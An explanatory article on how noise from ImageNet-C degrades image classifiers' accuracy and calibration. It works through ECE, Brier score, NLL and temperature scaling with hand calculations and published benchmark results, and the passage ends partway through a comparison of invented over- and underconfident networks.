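# How image classifiers' calibration degrades under noise, and why accuracy, ECE, Brier score and NLL can disagree

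## What is measured when noise is added to a classifier's test images?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. It also produces a probability for every class, and people who use the classifier's answer often need the probability too. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues give two examples in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017): a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when the camera network's confidence is low, and a diagnostic system should pass a patient to a human doctor when its confidence in the diagnosis is low.

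Researchers mostly test classifiers on clean photographs, but real cameras also produce grainy and damaged ones. A common robustness test therefore adds artificial noise to the test images and scores the same network again. The network usually classifies fewer images correctly. Separately, its probabilities may stop matching how often it is right. Researchers commonly measure these changes with accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score and negative log-likelihood (NLL). Each measure responds to different features of the same predictions, so they can move in different directions as the noise grows.

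### From raw outputs to confidence

Much of this research uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each picture the last layer of the network outputs 1,000 raw numbers, one per class, known as logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to one. With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

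The confidence of a prediction is the probability that the network assigns to its top-ranked class, 0.844 in this example. It depends on how far the top logit exceeds the others and on how many others there are. If the top logit exceeds 999 equal logits by 5, the confidence is only 0.13, because the small probabilities of the other classes add up. If the gap is 10, the confidence is 0.96. Noise in the image can shift the logits by a few units, so it may change the confidence greatly.

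A classifier is calibrated when it is right as often as its confidence implies. Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

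The probability on the left is taken over a population of images and their labels. Calibration is therefore a property of a network and a population together, not of a single prediction. Adding noise changes the population, so a network that is well calibrated on clean photographs may not be well calibrated on noisy ones.

The simplest measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy is the confidence gap, which is the mean confidence minus the accuracy on a set of images. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative gap means underconfidence. Guo and colleagues found a large positive gap in a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes. LeNet, a much older five-layer network, was less accurate on the same images, but its mean confidence stayed close to its accuracy. All of those images were clean, so a network can be miscalibrated before any noise is added.

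A reliability diagram shows the confidence levels at which a classifier's confidence and accuracy differ. A researcher sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots the accuracy within each bin as a bar. For a calibrated classifier, the tops of the bars follow the diagonal. A bar below the diagonal marks overconfidence, and one above it marks underconfidence. For example, if the predictions between 0.8 and 0.9 average 0.85 in confidence but only 60% of them are correct, that bar falls 25 points below the diagonal.

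The bars in a reliability diagram do not show how many images each bin holds, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may come from only a dozen images. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) therefore includes a histogram of the confidences along the top of its diagrams. The histogram is especially useful under noise, because predictions can move from one end of the confidence scale to the other while the bars hardly change.

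### ImageNet-C and its three noises

The usual source of noisy test images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of synthetic corruption to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), which makes 75 altered versions of the set. Severity 0 refers to the clean images. Researchers are supposed to train on ordinary images and use the corrupted ones only for testing, so that the scores measure how well a network handles corruptions it was not trained on.

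Only three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types are noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse. The other twelve are blurs, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital damage such as JPEG compression. Noise therefore makes up only one-fifth of an average over all of ImageNet-C, and error rates on noise can be much higher than on other corruptions. *VITA* (2022), a paper on data augmentation, lists error rates for AlexNet, an early deep network, averaged over the five severities. They are 88.6% for Gaussian noise, 89.4% for shot noise and 92.3% for impulse noise, compared with 60.7% for JPEG compression.

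The number of corruptions varies between papers. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra types for development work, including a fourth type of noise, speckle. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) summarises results over 16 types, and *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations, lists 19. A figure for "ImageNet-C" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which corruptions it includes.

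The three types of noise have different physical origins. Gaussian noise appears in low light, and *VITA* attributes it to the sensor, whose output fluctuates with illumination and temperature. Shot noise occurs because light consists of discrete photons, and the number that reach a sensor element in a fixed exposure time varies by chance. Impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, which consists of black and white specks. Its causes include bit errors in transmission and faults in the analogue-to-digital converter.

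The benchmark simulates each of the three types of noise with a short formula. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026), a study of a noise-resistant network design, lists all three formulas. YAMLE, a machine-learning package that adapts the benchmark's original code, uses the same operations and the same strengths for severities 1 to 5. The procedure first rescales the image so that every colour value $x$ lies between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). It then applies the noise independently to each pixel's three colour values, with a strength $c$ that depends on the severity.

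Gaussian noise adds a random error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{clip}(x + \varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, c^2)$$

The clip operation sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. It changes almost no mid-grey values at severity 1, but about 19% of them at severity 5. It also makes the noise lopsided at the extremes. A black value can only become brighter, and at severity 5 it rises to about 0.15 on average. Strong Gaussian noise therefore lightens the shadows and dims the highlights, which reduces contrast as well as detail.

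Shot noise replaces each value with a simulated photon count:

$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{clip}(n / c), \qquad n \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(c\,x)$$

The Poisson distribution describes how many independent random events occur in a fixed interval. For a pixel value $x$, the expected count is $cx$, so a smaller $c$ means fewer photons and a noisier image. Before clipping, the noisy value has mean $x$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{x/c}$. Pure black therefore doesn't change, and bright areas are affected most. At severity 5, where $c$ is 3, the output can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A mid-grey value becomes 0 with probability 0.22 and 1 with probability 0.19.

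Impulse noise leaves most values alone and destroys the rest:

$$\tilde{x} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } c/2 \\ 1 & \text{with probability } c/2 \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The noise is applied separately to each of a pixel's three colour values, so a damaged pixel usually becomes a coloured speck. The share of damaged pixels is also larger than $c$. At severity 5, the noise replaces 27% of the values, but 61% of the pixels have at least one value replaced.

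The table lists the noise strengths. It also gives the standard deviation of the error that shot and impulse noise cause in a mid-grey value of 0.5 before clipping, so that the noises can be compared on a common scale. For Gaussian noise, this standard deviation is $c$.

| Severity | Gaussian: standard deviation $c$ | Shot: scale $c$ | Shot: error on mid-grey | Impulse: fraction replaced $c$ | Impulse: error on mid-grey |
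|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 60 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 25 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The three start out nearly equal and then spread apart. The steps between severities are uneven, so severity is only a ranking, and the slope of a curve plotted against it has no clear meaning. The scale also doesn't carry over to other datasets. For images 32 pixels wide, such as those in CIFAR-10, the YAMLE code uses Gaussian standard deviations of only 0.04 to 0.10, so severity 5 has a smaller standard deviation there than severity 2 does on ImageNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C files as lightly compressed JPEGs, so each noisy image also has slight compression damage.

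Noisy test images keep their original labels, so a photograph of a frog counts as a frog at every severity. Ovadia and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of a shifted test set, in which the true label still belongs to one of the known classes. The assumption is sound in that noise does not change what was photographed, but people may no longer be able to recognise it. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing", and *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object.

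At the highest noise levels, low accuracy reflects information missing from the images as well as weakness in the network, and the benchmark does not separate the two. It is still fair to expect calibration, because a classifier that can extract little information from such images can give them a confidence of 0.1 and be right on one in ten of them.

### Four measures and a hand calculation

Accuracy is the share of images for which the top-ranked class is the true one. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. With $N$ images, $y_i$ for the true class of image $i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ for the predicted one,

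$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The probabilities matter only through their order: a correct answer at confidence 0.3 earns as much as one at 0.99.

Expected calibration error condenses the reliability diagram into one number. It takes the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$ and averages the differences, weighting each bin by the number of images in it:

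$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

ECE runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) put the usual number at 10 to 20 in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. They also point out that ECE uses only the probability of the top-ranked class and ignores those of the other 999. The result is an estimate whose bias depends on the bins and the number of images.

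The Brier score compares the whole list of probabilities with the truth. It writes the true label as 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other, takes the squared difference for each class, adds these up and averages over the images:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability the classifier assigns to class $k$ for image $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 if $k$ is the image's true class and 0 otherwise. The score ranges from 0 to 2, and lower is better. An image scores 2 only when the classifier puts all its probability on one wrong class.

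Negative log-likelihood looks at a single number per image, the probability of the true class, wherever that class ranks:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_{i,y_i}$$

NLL is 0 when every true class gets probability 1, and it has no upper limit. An image whose true class gets probability 0.1 has a loss of 2.3, and each further tenfold drop in probability adds another 2.3, so a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Training normally minimises NLL, under the name cross-entropy, so a network has already been optimised to keep it low on clean images. Guo and colleagues define NLL as a sum over images without dividing by $N$, so their version grows with the size of the test set.

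Four predictions over three classes are enough to work out all the measures by hand.

| Image | True class | Cat | Dog | Fox | Confidence | Correct | Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | yes | 0.015 | 0.105 |
| 2 | dog | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | no | 1.657 | 2.526 |
| 3 | fox | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes | 0.240 | 0.511 |
| 4 | dog | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | yes | 0.260 | 0.511 |

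Three of the four answers are correct, so the accuracy is 0.75. For image 2, the Brier entry is $0.90^2 + (0.08 - 1)^2 + 0.02^2 = 0.810 + 0.846 + 0.000 = 1.657$ (the parts are rounded), and the NLL entry is $-\ln 0.08 = 2.526$. Averaging the last two columns gives a Brier score of 0.543 and an NLL of 0.913. Image 2, the one confident mistake, accounts for about three-quarters of the Brier total and more than two-thirds of the NLL total.

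The ECE is calculated here with two bins. The two answers at 0.90 have an accuracy of 0.5 and the two at 0.60 have an accuracy of 1, so confidence and accuracy differ by 0.4 in each bin. Each bin holds half the images, so the ECE is $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$. The confidence gap, however, is zero, since the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75. Overconfidence in one bin cancels underconfidence in the other. The ECE is never smaller than the size of the confidence gap, and the two are equal only when no bin is overconfident while another is underconfident. If one bin held all four images, the ECE would also be zero.

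If 0.07 of the probability in image 2 moves from dog, the true class, to fox, the network still answers "cat" with confidence 0.90, so accuracy and ECE don't change. The Brier score rises from 0.543 to 0.578, about 7%. NLL rises from 0.913 to 1.433, or 57%, because the probability of the true class has dropped from 0.08 to 0.01.

Accuracy and NLL can disagree in trained networks too, even on clean images. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and found that, late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its NLL on the same images got worse.

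Some papers, including the one by Ovadia and colleagues, divide the Brier score by the number of classes, so published scores need checking before anyone compares them. With this division, the hand calculation would give 0.181 instead of 0.543, and a score of 0.5 on ImageNet would become 0.0005. The division doesn't change how classifiers rank on one dataset, but it makes similar scores from different papers, or from datasets with different numbers of classes, look far apart.

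### Proper scoring rules and temperature scaling

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse. The Brier score and NLL are both strictly proper. Each splits into a part for calibration and a part for refinement, which is how well the forecasts separate likely from unlikely outcomes. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, forecasting 0.9 instead of 0.7 raises the expected NLL from 0.61 to 0.76 and the expected Brier score from 0.42 to 0.50.

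ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and a useless classifier can get a perfect result on it. Suppose a test set has equally many images in each of 1,000 classes, and a classifier gives every class a probability of 0.001 for every image. It is right once in a thousand times, which matches its confidence, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.999 and its NLL is 6.91. These two values are useful baselines for noisy images. A network with an NLL above 6.91 on ImageNet would have scored better by giving every class the same probability.

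Temperature scaling is a way to correct a network's miscalibration without retraining. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. $T$ is usually the value that gives the lowest NLL on held-out images. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them, but the order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. For the logits 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.844 to 0.629.

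In tests by Guo and colleagues on clean ImageNet photographs, scaling with a single temperature cut the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. They assumed that the held-out images used to choose the temperature came from the same distribution as the test images. If the temperature is chosen on clean photographs, that assumption holds only at severity 0, where the test images have no added noise.

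## What happens to accuracy and confidence as the noise gets stronger?

A classifier usually becomes less accurate and less confident as the noise in its test images gets stronger. In ordinary ImageNet networks, however, mean confidence tends to fall more slowly than accuracy, so the networks become overconfident, and a user who relies on the lower confidence as a warning will underestimate the drop in accuracy.

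### The confidence gap and its relation to ECE

The confidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, records the difference between the two declines:

$$\text{gap on noisy images} = \text{gap on clean images} + \text{loss of accuracy} - \text{loss of confidence}$$

Suppose a network has an accuracy of 0.76 and a mean confidence of 0.78 on clean images, and noise lowers these to 0.30 and 0.46. Accuracy falls by 0.46 but confidence by only 0.32, so the gap between them grows from 0.02 to 0.16. Now suppose the network starts out underconfident, with an accuracy of 0.76 and a mean confidence of 0.70. Mild noise that lowers accuracy by 0.10 and confidence by 0.04 closes the gap, leaving both at 0.66, and only stronger noise makes the network overconfident.

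The gap is the same weighted sum over the bins as ECE, but it keeps the sign of each difference:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

Let $O$ be the total contribution of the overconfident bins to ECE and $U$ the total contribution of the underconfident ones. Then the gap is $O - U$ and ECE is $O + U$, which gives

$$\text{ECE} = |\text{gap}| + 2\min(O, U).$$

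The last term is never negative, so ECE cannot be smaller than the absolute gap. The term is zero when the errors in all bins have the same sign. For example, if $O = 0.09$ and $U = 0.03$, the gap is 0.06 and ECE is 0.12.

In practice, ECE is often nearly equal to confidence minus accuracy. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, found this in all 22 combinations of network and dataset they tested. For example, on one set of ordinary test images, a ResNet-50 had a confidence of 93.4%, an accuracy of 91.0% and an ECE of 2.5 points.

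The inequality is also useful when a study reports accuracy and ECE but not mean confidence. Mean confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so readers can calculate the range it must fall in.

### Pooled results on ImageNet

The standard reference for calibration on corrupted images is the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet for 90 epochs, altering the training images only with random flips and crops. They then tested it on 80 corrupted versions of the test set, covering 16 types of corruption at five severities. They compared this plain network, which they call "vanilla", with several methods for improving the predicted probabilities, and concluded that accuracy and the quality of the probabilities both got worse as corruption increased, whatever the method.

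The table gives the plain network's quartiles across all the corrupted versions. For example, a quarter of the versions had an ECE of 0.057 or less, and a quarter had 0.164 or more.

| Measure | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Brier score | 0.553 | 0.733 | 0.914 |
| NLL | 1.859 | 2.912 | 4.305 |

The Brier scores here must be undivided sums, despite the division in the paper's formula, which would limit the score to 0.002 on ImageNet.

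Raising $e$ to the power of minus the NLL gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network assigned to the true classes. This mean is 16% at the lower quartile of NLL, 5% at the median and 1.4% at the upper quartile. Even 1.4% is better than the 0.1% that a uniform guess over 1,000 classes gives. The upper-quartile Brier score of 0.914, however, is close to the uniform guess's 0.999.

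These figures pool noise with blur, weather and digital damage, so they do not describe noise in particular. The quartiles were also computed separately for each measure. The corrupted set with the median ECE need not be the one with the median NLL, so a column of the table need not describe a single set of images. The table therefore cannot show whether the three measures rise together. The measures can also rank methods differently. A version of the network with dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units, had a lower ECE than the plain network but worse Brier scores and NLL.

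### Gaussian, shot and impulse noise on ImageNet

Noise is among the most damaging corruptions in ImageNet-C. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) lists a standard ResNet-50's accuracy on each corruption, averaged over the five severities. The network classified 76.1% of clean images correctly, but only 29.3% of those with Gaussian noise, 27.0% with shot noise and 23.8% with impulse noise. Its average over the other twelve corruptions was 42.3%, and only glass blur, at 26.8%, was about as damaging as noise. A 152-layer ResNet was more accurate on all three noises (35.7%, 34.3% and 29.6%), but impulse noise was still the most damaging and Gaussian noise the least.

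An average over severities doesn't show how little noise it takes to cause a mistake. The same study gradually increased Gaussian noise and recorded how much it took to make the ResNet-50 misclassify each image. The median was 39.0, measured as the length (L2 norm) of the change across all the image's colour values. A 224 by 224 pixel image has about 150,000 colour values, so this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.10. That is between severity 1 (0.08) and severity 2 (0.12) on the ImageNet-C scale, so noise near the lower end of the scale is enough to make the model misclassify a typical photograph.

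The calibration figures for individual types of noise come from *Variational Kernel Design for Internal Noise* (2026), which is mainly about a new training method. Its baseline was a set of ResNet-50 networks trained without that method from three random starts and tested on seven ImageNet-C corruptions. The table gives the baseline's accuracy and ECE, averaged over the five severities.

| Test images | Accuracy | ECE |
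|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.765 | 0.030 |
| Shot noise | 0.289 | 0.171 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.308 | 0.156 |
| Glass blur | 0.273 | 0.122 |
| Pixelation | 0.462 | 0.096 |
| Motion blur | 0.396 | 0.089 |
| JPEG compression | 0.547 | 0.059 |
| Defocus blur | about 0.40 | 0.038 |

Of the seven corruptions, shot and Gaussian noise had the highest calibration errors, more than five times the clean value. Low accuracy alone does not explain this, because the network was less accurate on glass blur than on either noise, yet better calibrated. Defocus blur and motion blur reduced its accuracy by almost the same amount, but its ECE was more than twice as high on motion blur. The type of corruption therefore affects how well confidence matches accuracy. The average ECE over all seven corruptions is 0.105, which understates the error on noise by about a third.

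The study doesn't report mean confidence for each corruption, but the inequality above limits what it could be. With Gaussian noise, accuracy plus ECE is 0.308 + 0.156, so mean confidence was at most 0.464. On clean images it was at least 0.765 − 0.030, or 0.735. Confidence must therefore have fallen by at least 0.27, while accuracy fell by 0.46. If the network was overconfident in every bin on the noisy images, confidence fell by between 0.27 and 0.33, roughly 60% to 70% of the drop in accuracy. The results for shot noise are nearly the same. The network became much less confident on noisy images, but its confidence probably fell less than its accuracy.

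This evidence is more limited than the accuracy results. The seven corruptions do not include impulse noise. The study also averages over severities, so its figures do not show at which noise strength the calibration error grows fastest.

### Calibration error by severity on CIFAR-100-C

Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026) break down results by severity for all three noises on smaller images in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*. They tested a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on CIFAR-100-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the 100-class CIFAR-100 images. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another, while a ResNet slides small filters across the image.

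The paper also tests ways of correcting the network's confidence, including its own variant of temperature scaling. This variant chooses a temperature for each prediction by ranking its confidence against the confidences on a set of clean images, with low-ranked predictions getting a higher temperature. It was fitted on clean images and applied unchanged to the corrupted ones. The table lists ECE in percent, before and after this correction.

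| Severity | Gaussian: before / after | Shot: before / after | Impulse: before / after | All 15 corruptions: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4 / 6.1 | 18.2 / 3.8 | 20.2 / 1.8 | 15.7 / 3.4 |
| 2 | 39.3 / 11.9 | 26.3 / 6.3 | 28.5 / 3.4 | 19.0 / 4.2 |
| 3 | 48.8 / 15.7 | 42.6 / 14.0 | 37.5 / 7.6 | 22.6 / 5.4 |
| 4 | 51.7 / 16.9 | 48.0 / 16.4 | 51.1 / 15.9 | 26.7 / 7.2 |
| 5 | 55.5 / 18.7 | 54.7 / 19.7 | 57.2 / 20.3 | 33.0 / 9.9 |

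On clean images, the network's ECE was 10.8% before correction and 2.3% after it. ECE rises with each increase in severity for all three noises. At severity 5, the three noises have the highest ECEs before correction of all 15 corruptions, followed by reduced contrast at 49.7%. If the network is overconfident in every bin, an ECE of 57.2% means that its mean confidence is about 57 points higher than its accuracy, and therefore at least 57%.

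Calibration error grows more slowly at the upper severities. For Gaussian noise, about 85% of the total increase has happened by severity 3. The benchmark's severity levels are not evenly spaced, which may explain part of the slowdown. Accuracy also can't fall much further once almost no answers are correct, so more noise can then widen the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising confidence.

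The correction removes about two-thirds of the error on strong noise, but the remaining error is about eight times the corrected error on clean images. Noise and reduced contrast remain the hardest cases after correction. Ordinary temperature scaling, with a single temperature fitted on clean images, helps much less, lowering the error on Gaussian noise at severity 5 only from 55.5% to 48.7%. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that a change in the images may alter the scale of the confidences more than their order, which would favour a method based on ranks.

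The levels in this table are not a reliable guide to levels on ImageNet, because the network, number of classes and image size are all different, and the usual noise settings for small images are weaker. Within the table, the error changes differently with severity for each of the three noises. Impulse noise causes the smallest uncorrected error at severity 3 and the largest at severity 5.

### How much of the damage is avoidable?

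Missing information accounts for only part of the lost accuracy, because other training methods can make a network much more accurate on noisy images. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* further trained the pretrained ResNet-50 on a mixture of clean images and images with Gaussian noise. When this noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy rose from 29% to 58% on Gaussian noise, from 27% to 59% on shot noise and from 24% to 57% on impulse noise. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%.

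The study also trained a classifier against noise that a second network had learned to make as harmful as possible. The median amount of Gaussian noise needed to make this classifier fail was 136.7, compared with 39.0 for the standard one. The higher figure corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5, which is stronger than severity 5. Since the same architecture can still classify many images at that noise level, a large part of the standard classifier's lost accuracy comes from its lack of training on noise, rather than from missing information in the images.

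Training with noise improves calibration as well. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) trained an 18-layer ResNet on images with Gaussian noise of varying strength and tested it on other kinds of noise. It measured calibration with the root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the difference in each bin before averaging and so gives large differences more weight than ECE. Compared with standard training, the error was 24.8 points lower on noisy CIFAR-10 images, 25.1 on CIFAR-100 and 13.4 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

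Confidence can also become better calibrated with almost no change in accuracy. The training method in *Variational Kernel Design for Internal Noise* leaves the images clean and multiplies the features in a late layer by a random pattern that is always positive and varies smoothly across the image. On Gaussian noise, this cut the ECE from 0.156 to 0.076, while accuracy only moved from 0.308 to 0.310. On shot noise, the ECE fell from 0.171 to 0.083, again with nearly the same accuracy.

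### What noise may do inside the network

Researchers have proposed several mutually compatible explanations for why noise does so much damage, and some have stronger evidence than others.

The three noises alter each colour value independently, so they mainly damage patterns a few pixels wide, such as fur or woven cloth. Larger shapes are less affected because independent errors partly cancel. The average of $n$ errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. At severity 5, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.38 for a single value on this scale, but only about 0.04 for the average over a block of 10 by 10 pixels, ignoring clipping. Noise should therefore harm a network that identifies animals by their fur more than one that identifies them by their outline.

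Some of the accuracy results fit this account. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* reports results for a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary photographs and stylised ones, in which an algorithm had replaced the original textures with those of paintings. Texture is a poor guide to the class of a stylised image, so this training encourages the network to rely on shape. Its accuracy was 41% on Gaussian noise, 40% on shot noise and 37% on impulse noise, 12 to 13 points higher than the standard network's. Its average gain on the other twelve corruptions was only about 4 points. Another network used anti-aliasing, which smooths the features before the network reduces their resolution. It gained 6 to 7 points on the three types of noise and 2 on the other corruptions.

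Neither result isolates texture as the cause. AugMix, which trains on blends of several random alterations of each photograph, did as well on noise as training on stylised images, although its designers did not aim it at texture in particular. A greater variety of training images may be enough to produce the improvement. These comparisons also measure only accuracy, so they do not explain why confidence stays too high.

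**Shifted activation statistics.** Many networks, including the standard ResNets, use batch normalisation. During training, it rescales each internal feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the current batch of images. During testing, it uses averages of the means and variances recorded during training on clean photographs.

Noise makes these stored values wrong. A filter in the first layer computes a weighted sum of nearby colour values, so independent noise adds a random error to its output. If the output has variance $v$ on clean images and the noise adds variance $s^2$, dividing by the stored standard deviation gives a feature whose standard deviation is

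$$\sqrt{\frac{v + s^2}{v}}$$

when the next layer expects 1. If the noise contributes as much variance as the image, the result is 1.41. The means shift too. ResNets set negative values to zero after normalisation, so random errors around zero no longer cancel: an error with standard deviation $s$ leaves an average of about $0.4s$. The next layer then receives features with the wrong mean as well as the wrong variance. The effect on confidence could go either way, because larger features can produce larger logits while noise can also bury the features that separate one class from another.

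*Counterbalancing Teacher* (2022), which proposes a way to regularise batch-normalised networks, offers indirect support. It reports corruption error, which is a network's error as a percentage of AlexNet's on the same corruption. In preliminary tests, the method lowered a ResNet-50's corruption error from 79 to 69 on Gaussian noise, from 80 to 69 on shot noise and from 82 to 70 on impulse noise. The average over all 15 corruptions fell by less than 4 points, and the error on frost rose by 10. The method therefore helped more with noise than with most other corruptions, but it changed how the network learned, so the experiment cannot show that wrong statistics caused the original errors. A more direct test would be to recompute the stored statistics on noisy images, change nothing else, and measure how much accuracy and calibration recover.

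Batch normalisation cannot be the whole explanation. Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, which computes new statistics for each image, but the transformer that Chakraborty and colleagues tested still had calibration errors above 50% on strong noise.

**Noise can pull predictions towards a few classes.** Noise makes very different photographs look more alike. If it also adds a similar component to their internal features, it will raise the logits of the same few classes, perhaps those whose training photographs were grainy or finely textured. The network would then choose those classes for many unrelated images. On a test set with equally many images per class, a network that only predicts $m$ of the $K$ classes cannot have an accuracy above $m/K$, since it gets every image from the other classes wrong. With 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the limit is 1%. The network can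 still be very confident, because the favoured logits can be much higher than the others.

This hypothesis would explain high confidence on heavily damaged images. Accuracy and ECE cannot test it, because neither depends on which wrong class the network predicted. Counting how often the network predicts each class at each severity would test it.

### Visible damage compared with unfamiliar objects

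A network can lose accuracy because the images are damaged or because they show kinds of objects missing from its training data. Su and colleagues compared how much a network's confidence falls in each case. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers to recognize broad categories from only some of the subtypes in each. For example, a network might learn "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on undamaged photographs of other breeds, where the correct answer is still "dog".

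They applied all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities to test images of the familiar subtypes. Stronger corruption lowers confidence more, so they compared corruption with unseen subtypes at the same loss of accuracy. For each corruption, they interpolated between severities to find the strength that lowered accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did. They then averaged the loss of confidence over every corruption that could lower accuracy that much. The table gives the results in percentage points.

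| Dataset | Loss of accuracy | Confidence lost to corruption | Confidence lost to unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 30.3 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Living things, 17 categories | 32.4 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Non-living things, 26 categories | 38.6 | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| iNaturalist, 25 categories of species | 12.6 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Mean | 28.5 | 17.3 | 9.9 |

On average, the networks' confidence fell by 17.3 points on corrupted images and by 9.9 points on intact images of unseen subtypes. Under corruption, confidence fell by only about 0.6 points for every point of accuracy lost, so the confidence gap grew by about 11 points. This ratio hardly varies between the four datasets and is close to the 60% to 70% estimated above for Gaussian noise on ImageNet. However, some newer networks lose confidence fast enough for their ECE to fall.

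The results for corruptions combine noise with other types of image damage, and the mix differs between datasets. Fourteen corruptions could be matched on the ImageNet categories but only three on iNaturalist, because most corruptions there reduced accuracy more than the unseen subtypes did, even at severity 1. The difference between the effects of corruptions and unseen subtypes also depends on training. The networks in the table were trained from random weights on only the broad categories. When Su and colleagues instead used a network pretrained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it lost more confidence on unseen subtypes, and its ratio of lost confidence to lost accuracy there was similar to the ratio for corruptions.

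## Why does calibration error rise with noise for some networks and fall for others?

Whether ECE rises or falls under noise depends largely on how over- or underconfident the network is on clean images. Noise usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, so it makes an overconfident network worse calibrated. In an underconfident network, the gap between accuracy and confidence first shrinks, so ECE can fall even as the network makes more errors. ECE rises only once stronger noise has made the network overconfident.

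### Where the gap starts and where it changes sign

The table compares two invented networks with the same accuracy. Both lose 0.6 points of confidence for each point of accuracy they lose, about the ratio that Su and colleagues measured on corrupted images. The only difference is that, on clean images, network A is slightly overconfident and network B is clearly underconfident.

| Severity | Accuracy of both | A: confidence | A: gap | B: confidence | B: gap |
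|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.88 | +0.03 | 0.75 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 | 0.72 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.82 | +0.07 | 0.69 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.76 | +0.11 | 0.63 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.70 | +0.15 | 0.57 | +0.02 |
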